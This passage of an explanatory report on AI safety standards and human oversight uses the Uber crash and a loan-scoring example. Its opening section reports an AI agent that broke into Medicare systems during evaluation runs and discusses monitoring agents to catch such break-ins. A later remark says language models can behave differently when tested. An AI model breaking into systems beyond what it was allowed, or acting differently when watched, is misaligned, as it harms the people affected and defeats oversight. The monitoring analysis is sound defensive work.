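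#### What might have revealed it sooner

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. Staff there noticed the email the next day in a routine check of an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

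The Code's reporting rules could have shortened only part of this delay. A provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI has signed the Code, but it is debatable whether a breach with no known access to personal data counts as serious. Reports go to European authorities, so Australia might still have had to wait. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed, according to Uuk.

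Shortening the first 54 days would have required monitoring the agents while they were running. Ordinary tests before release would have been little use. If one run in 100 million involves a break-in, a test of 3,000 runs will almost certainly miss it, but two billion runs will contain about 20 break-ins. Monitoring that many runs is difficult because even a program that wrongly flagged only one harmless run in 10,000 would produce 200,000 false alarms, or 10,000 for each real break-in. The company would need to stop suspicious runs automatically or use further checks to decide which ones people should read.

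A precise reliability requirement would have been most useful here. An auditor could have planted simulated break-ins among the agents' runs and counted how many the monitoring software caught within a set time, such as ten minutes. If it caught all of 59 varied examples, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it would catch more than 95% of similar break-ins. The examples would have to include quiet attacks through a public web form as well as obvious ones, or the software could pass and still miss another incident like the one at Medicare. A standard could require such a test without specifying how the agent works.

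## The people and organisations around the system

Most of the safeguards that might have stopped or revealed the Medicare breach lay outside the model, such as limits on the agent's internet access, software to monitor its requests, and staff to read the warnings. Researchers who take a socio-technical view think the same is true of AI safety in general. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats people and institutions as parts of an AI system. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from a US research institute, includes bureaucracy, working conditions, social conventions and power among the factors that determine how safe a technology is in practice.

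Their argument rests on an old finding of safety engineering, that accidents can happen when every part works as intended. Suppose the provider of the three-factor scorecard changes the starting score from 400 points to 420. The ranking of applicants stays the same, and the provider tells lenders in the release notes to raise their cut-off from 460 to 480. One lender's IT department installs the update overnight, but nobody in the credit department reads the notes. The lender then approves people who would have scored 440 the day before, and some of them can't repay. The model is as reliable as before, and anyone can still add up the points by hand.

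### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 public documents about the crash and gives this sequence of events.

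| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The software detected Herzberg. It then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and lost the record of her movements at each switch. |
| 1.5 seconds before | It classified her as an "other" object in the car's lane, assumed she was stationary and planned a slight change of course. |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classified her as a bicycle and recognised an emergency, which started a one-second delay meant to filter out false alarms. |
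| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended and an alarm sounded. The software did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to when a crash was imminent. |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked. |

The one-second delay greatly reduced how much the car could slow before impact. At 7 m/s², the slowing rate used in the earlier pedestrian example, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the car's speed by nearly half, while braking 0.2 seconds before would have cut it by less than a tenth.

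Uber relied on the operator to make up for the software's limits, but it gave her no warning when the delay began. She had looked away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television programme. Five months earlier Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but managers checked the footage only occasionally and kept no record of the checks.

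The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. That simpler system would probably have prevented a fatal collision. According to press reports, Uber restricted its own software's emergency braking a few days after managers set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride.

Macrae sorts the causes into five sources of risk. The last column of the table applies them to the loan-scoring system.

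| Source of risk | Example from Uber | Question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | A wrong classification stopped the next program from predicting Herzberg's path. | Can a wrong score lead to a refusal letter before anyone sees it? |
| Organisational | Nobody routinely checked whether operators were paying attention. | How many applications must each officer handle in an hour? |
| Technological | Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking. | Has the lender dropped its older credit checks? |
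| Epistemic, meaning what the organisation knows | Serious near misses reportedly waited several days for review. | How long do complaints about wrong refusals wait? |
| Cultural | Staff had no authority to halt testing. | Has an officer ever suspended the system, and what happened next? |

The crash is evidence that a system's surroundings determine whether a software fault kills someone. The same software might have produced only a near miss if Volvo's braking system had been switched on, or if there had been a second, attentive operator. The detection software was plainly unreliable, however, so the crash is not a clean example of a reliable model in unsafe surroundings.

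The analysis also covers only one accident, and 23 of the 48 documents are press reports, some of which rely on unnamed sources. Macrae calls the framework provisional. Many technology companies have ambitious targets and overworked staff, and without comparing companies that had no fatal crash, it is hard to tell which of these conditions did the most harm. The evidence that the disabled brakes and the missing alert contributed is stronger because each has a direct physical link to the collision.

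Federal investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Uber crash and listed the company's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The researcher Elish, quoted in MIT Technology Review, wants regulators to consider whether a system's design "sets up human operators along the way for failure or success". A loan officer who approves a bad score could similarly be blamed even if their workload left no time to question it.

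### Whether a standard can test an organisation

If safety depends on staffing, targets and culture, a standard that covers all of them may be too broad to test. An assessor can test a model by rerunning it on 3,000 applications, but has no comparable way to test a company's culture. Two assessors might also disagree about whether a firm discourages complaints, and the Commission's criteria call for reproducible tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more narrowly that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight.

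*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes layered standards much like those of Tamponi and colleagues, with each sector setting its own performance limits. Under this proposal, the measured property, such as an error rate, would have to stay within a stated range across repeated tests, but the outputs would no longer have to be identical.

The same idea applies to people. No officer behaves identically twice, but a tester can measure how many of 200 planted mistakes a group of officers catches. One study on the Data & Society list proposes evaluating generative AI at three levels: the model's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on wider systems. Controlled experiments are possible at the second level, but the third is much harder to test before release.

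An auditor can check much of the rest. "A healthy safety culture" is too vague to test, but an auditor can do a check that Uber would have failed before the crash: look for a named person with authority to stop the system, ask staff whether they know who it is, and run a drill to see how long stopping takes.

Developers can also use Macrae's framework before anything goes wrong. *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* describes how a researcher took three engineers and computer scientists through the five sources of risk to find hazards in a planned robot swarm for a public cloakroom. This kind of exercise can find risks that model tests miss, but it cannot show that it has found every risk. A standard could require the exercise, followed by measurements for the risks it finds. Culture would remain the weakest part, because a company can write a procedure for raising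 concerns and still punish the people who use it.

### Whether a person will catch the mistake

A human overseer can correct a model's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that overseers correct, and r the share of its correct results that they wrongly overrule. Oversight reduces the number of mistakes only if

c(1 − a) > ra

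Model A makes 8,000 mistakes per 100,000 applications. If officers correct 20% of them, they remove 1,600. If they also wrongly overrule 2% of the 92,000 correct results, they add 1,840, and the lender ends up with 8,240 mistakes. These officers would reduce the total only if they wrongly overruled less than about 1.7% of correct results. With a model that was 99% accurate, the limit would be about 0.2%, so it is harder for officers to improve on a more accurate model.

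*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

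People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they cover older systems, and many used artificial tasks. The pattern still makes sense for lending, where loan officers are most likely to help when they have information the model lacks, such as news that an applicant's employer has just closed.

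Even experts can follow a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong, so these figures don't show how often a real system would mislead a radiologist.

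#### What explanations add

Explanations are supposed to help people tell good outputs from bad ones. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Some saw predictions from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one, for example one that favoured pneumonia in every patient over 80. The explanations were coloured maps showing which parts of the X-ray influenced the model.

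| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The maps for the biased model often highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have been a warning. But they recovered only about two points of the lost accuracy, which could be due to chance.

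In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Seeing the AI's answers improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

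Showing people how a model works doesn't reliably help them catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model weighed two features were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

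None of these experiments tested loan officers, and a different kind of explanation might help more. An explanation that flags a debt missing from the application form gives the officer a fact to check, whereas a colour map of an X-ray leaves the clinician to decide what each patch means. Still, the experiments show that it isn't safe to assume an explanation will help. All of this concerns whether people can use an explanation, which is a separate question from whether it is faithful to the model.

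### Article 14 and the draft oversight standard

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output. An on-screen warning might meet this requirement. But the radiologists' results suggest that general expertise does not protect people enough from automation bias, and a warning seems unlikely to do much more.

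*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act divides these duties between provider and deployer. The division is awkward because the provider designs the screen, but the lender sets the targets and decides how many officers to employ. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the lender must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, and must suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. An officer with the required competence, training and authority could still have only 90 seconds to review each application.

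TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists common false assumptions about oversight. Uber's engineers made two of them, assuming that a system will hand control to a person in unusual situations and that automation doesn't influence human judgement.

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, seems to take such problems seriously. DIN has published its contents list, with clauses on the time available to react, on overload, and on cases in which nobody could intervene in time. It has three types of oversight:

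- **Retrospective review.** An officer checks a sample of last week's refusals.
- **Intervention after an alert.** The software holds an application with a missing credit record until an officer has looked at it.
- **Continuous monitoring.** A person watches the system as it runs, as Uber's operator was supposed to.

The clause on reaction time would have been useful for Uber, because an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact is too late for anyone to react. A provider that had to compare the warning time with human reaction time would have to warn earlier or let the car brake by itself. The draft also has a clause on limits to the remaining risk when the deployer carries out the oversight, which might stop a provider from leaving a lender's staff to deal with a serious hazard.

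One clause covers testing for automation bias. It starts on the same page as the clauses on awareness of the bias and on interpreting outputs, so it is probably too short to contain a detailed test with a pass mark. A provider might claim to have tested for the bias by asking officers whether they felt able to disagree with the score.

A better test would mix invented applications into the officers' ordinary work, half with a correct score and half with a wrong one, without telling the officers which were which. Suppose they correct 60 of 200 wrong scores and overrule 4 of 200 correct ones. With model A, correcting 30% of wrong scores makes oversight worthwhile if the officers overrule fewer than 2.6% of correct ones. The measured rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 5%, so the lender would need many more correctly scored applications to know whether its officers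 help.

The officers might also behave better because they know some applications are tests, a problem also seen in language models. Regular testing over several months would reduce this problem, since few people can stay unusually alert for that long.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately. If each independently misses half of the false matches, together they miss a quarter. But if the second person can see the first one's answer, the two may catch few more false matches than one person would alone. The draft has a clause on keeping reviewers independent, and lenders could use the same precaution for their largest loans.

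### What logs can show

Logs can show whether officers still behave as they did during an oversight test a year earlier. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists three purposes for these records: finding risks and major system changes, monitoring the system after release, and helping deployers supervise it.

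The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, went out for public enquiry in May 2026 and is planned for publication on 30 May 2027. The text published by iTeh Standards requires the provider to choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. "Traceability" here means that the provider or an authority (the definition doesn't mention the applicant) can use the logs to reconstruct how the system was working, and to check that it was the version placed on the market and was operating within its intended purpose.

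The level depends partly on the possible harm. The provider has to answer questions about each hazardous situation it has found, and the first is whether any resulting harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace it to its source.

That rule could make a large difference in lending. The Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, but a borrower may default on a three-year loan in its last year. The draft states precisely what follows if the resulting bankruptcy is irreversible, but it leaves the provider to decide whether it is. If the provider decides that it is, six months of logs will not be enough. If the provider decides that people recover from bankruptcy, this rule won't extend the period.

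The draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen. If officers normally overrule 6% of scores, a month with no overrulings is an event and might mean they have stopped checking. The contents list at DIN also includes events for monitoring after release, events that help the deployer, and a clause on continually reassessing what to log.

For the technical details, the draft refers to an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international committee writes the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. According to VDE, an earlier draft had three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It also covered error messages, failed operations, retries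 and escalation to a person.

#### The part that system logs miss

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. For the loan system, a log might show a score of 444 at 10:02 and a refusal at 10:03, but not whether the officer opened the payslip, read the explanation or knew that she was allowed to disagree.

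Recording more of this would help investigators but would also mean recording employees minute by minute. A lender could limit the intrusion by logging whether the officer opened the relevant documents, rather than recording her screen, and by barring managers from using the logs to set targets. The draft has a clause on protecting logs and privacy.

People can also miss events that a system has recorded. Uber's cameras recorded the operator looking away, and its test drivers regularly reported pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. Macrae concludes that a company should run a system only as much as it can learn from the results. If a lender's monitoring software flags 500 unusual decisions a week and staff can review 200, the backlog will reach 3,000 in ten weeks. The lender should hire more reviewers, improve the software or use the system less.

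#### Evidence from use

Logs can reveal faults that are too rare to show up in tests before release. If the software uses the wrong credit history for one applicant in 10,000, it will probably pass a test of 2,995 applications. In 300,000 real applications, the fault would appear about 30 times, and a program that compared names and dates of birth could find most of them.

Records of how often staff overrule a system can show the effects of changes that no test before release could measure, such as a branch manager introducing a new target. Suppose loan officers in that branch overruled 60 of 1,000 scores before the change and five of 1,000 after it. The fall is too large to be chance, but the model may also have improved that month. The lender would need to plant some mistakes to find out whether officers still notice them.

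Unlike failures in laboratory tests, the failures this evidence records harm real people. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable way to find mistakes only if the lender can reverse them. Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and setting rules in advance for when it needs a new assessment. A lender might start with 1,000 applications in one branch, check all of them by hand, and stop if it finds more than two cases of mistaken identity.

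Monitoring may also reveal a problem that only the provider can fix. Ansell's *The AI Two-Step* contrasts organisations whose staff can understand and repair their technology with those that leave repairs to specialists. If loan officers can report that the system misread a credit history and see what the provider did about it, they have more reason to keep reporting.

### Frameworks that combine the parts

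Four documents are meant to connect technical properties such as accuracy with the work of the organisation. They need a way to handle conflicts between the two. For example, the loan company might have to choose between an opaque model that is 92% accurate and a readable one that is 91% accurate.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" as the base for its other characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, fairness and interpretability. This is sensible because explaining a model's score doesn't help if the score is useless. But it does not mean that accuracy always comes first. If two models are both accurate enough to be useful, the framework's reliance on validity and reliability as a base is no reason to prefer one with 92% accuracy to one with 91%.

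The framework's 2023 edition says that the characteristics it lists can conflict. It tells organisations to consider the context and resolve such conflicts transparently, in a way they can justify. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes would leave the advice on trade-offs unchanged.

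Under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, an organisation sets its own objectives and risk criteria, then goes through a list of controls and justifies any it leaves out. The suggested objectives include robustness, transparency and explainability, but the standard doesn't rank them, so company policy determines which takes priority. An auditor can check whether a company followed its policy, but a company with the opposite policy could pass the same audit. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of this work in Europe, because an annex of CEN's draft quality management standard, *prEN 18286*, matches the clauses of the two documents.

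China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, is also guidance. It covers technical weaknesses, such as poor explainability and unreliable outputs, and AI's effects on society. It grades risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it operates. The loan company could use the grading to decide how cautious to be, but not which model to choose. The framework also emphasises keeping AI under human control, which might favour the readable model in critical uses.

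ISO, IEC and the UN's International Telecommunication Union issued the Seoul Statement at a standards summit in December 2025. They committed to including socio-technical aspects in their standards and to understanding better how standards affect human rights. The statement is a declaration of intent, so nobody can test a product against it, and its effect will depend on what the committees write next.

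| Document | Who can check compliance | What to do when accuracy and interpretability conflict |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | Decide according to context and justify the choice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification auditors | Follow the company's own objectives and risk criteria |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Nobody directly, because it is guidance | No rule; higher-graded risks need more caution |
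| Seoul Statement | Nobody | No rule |

Under the socio-technical view, the company could make this choice less arbitrary by comparing the decisions that officers make with each model. Suppose officers correct 10% of the opaque model's mistakes and 25% of the readable one's, and wrongly overrule 1% of correct scores from either. Per 100,000 applications, 8,120 decisions would be wrong with the opaque model and 7,660 with the readable one. If officers corrected only 10% of the readable model's mistakes too, it would do worse than the opaque model, with 9,010 wrong decisions. The apartment experiment is a reason not to assume that officers will correct more of the readable model's mistakes, so the company would have to plant mistakes and count how many its officers catch with each model.
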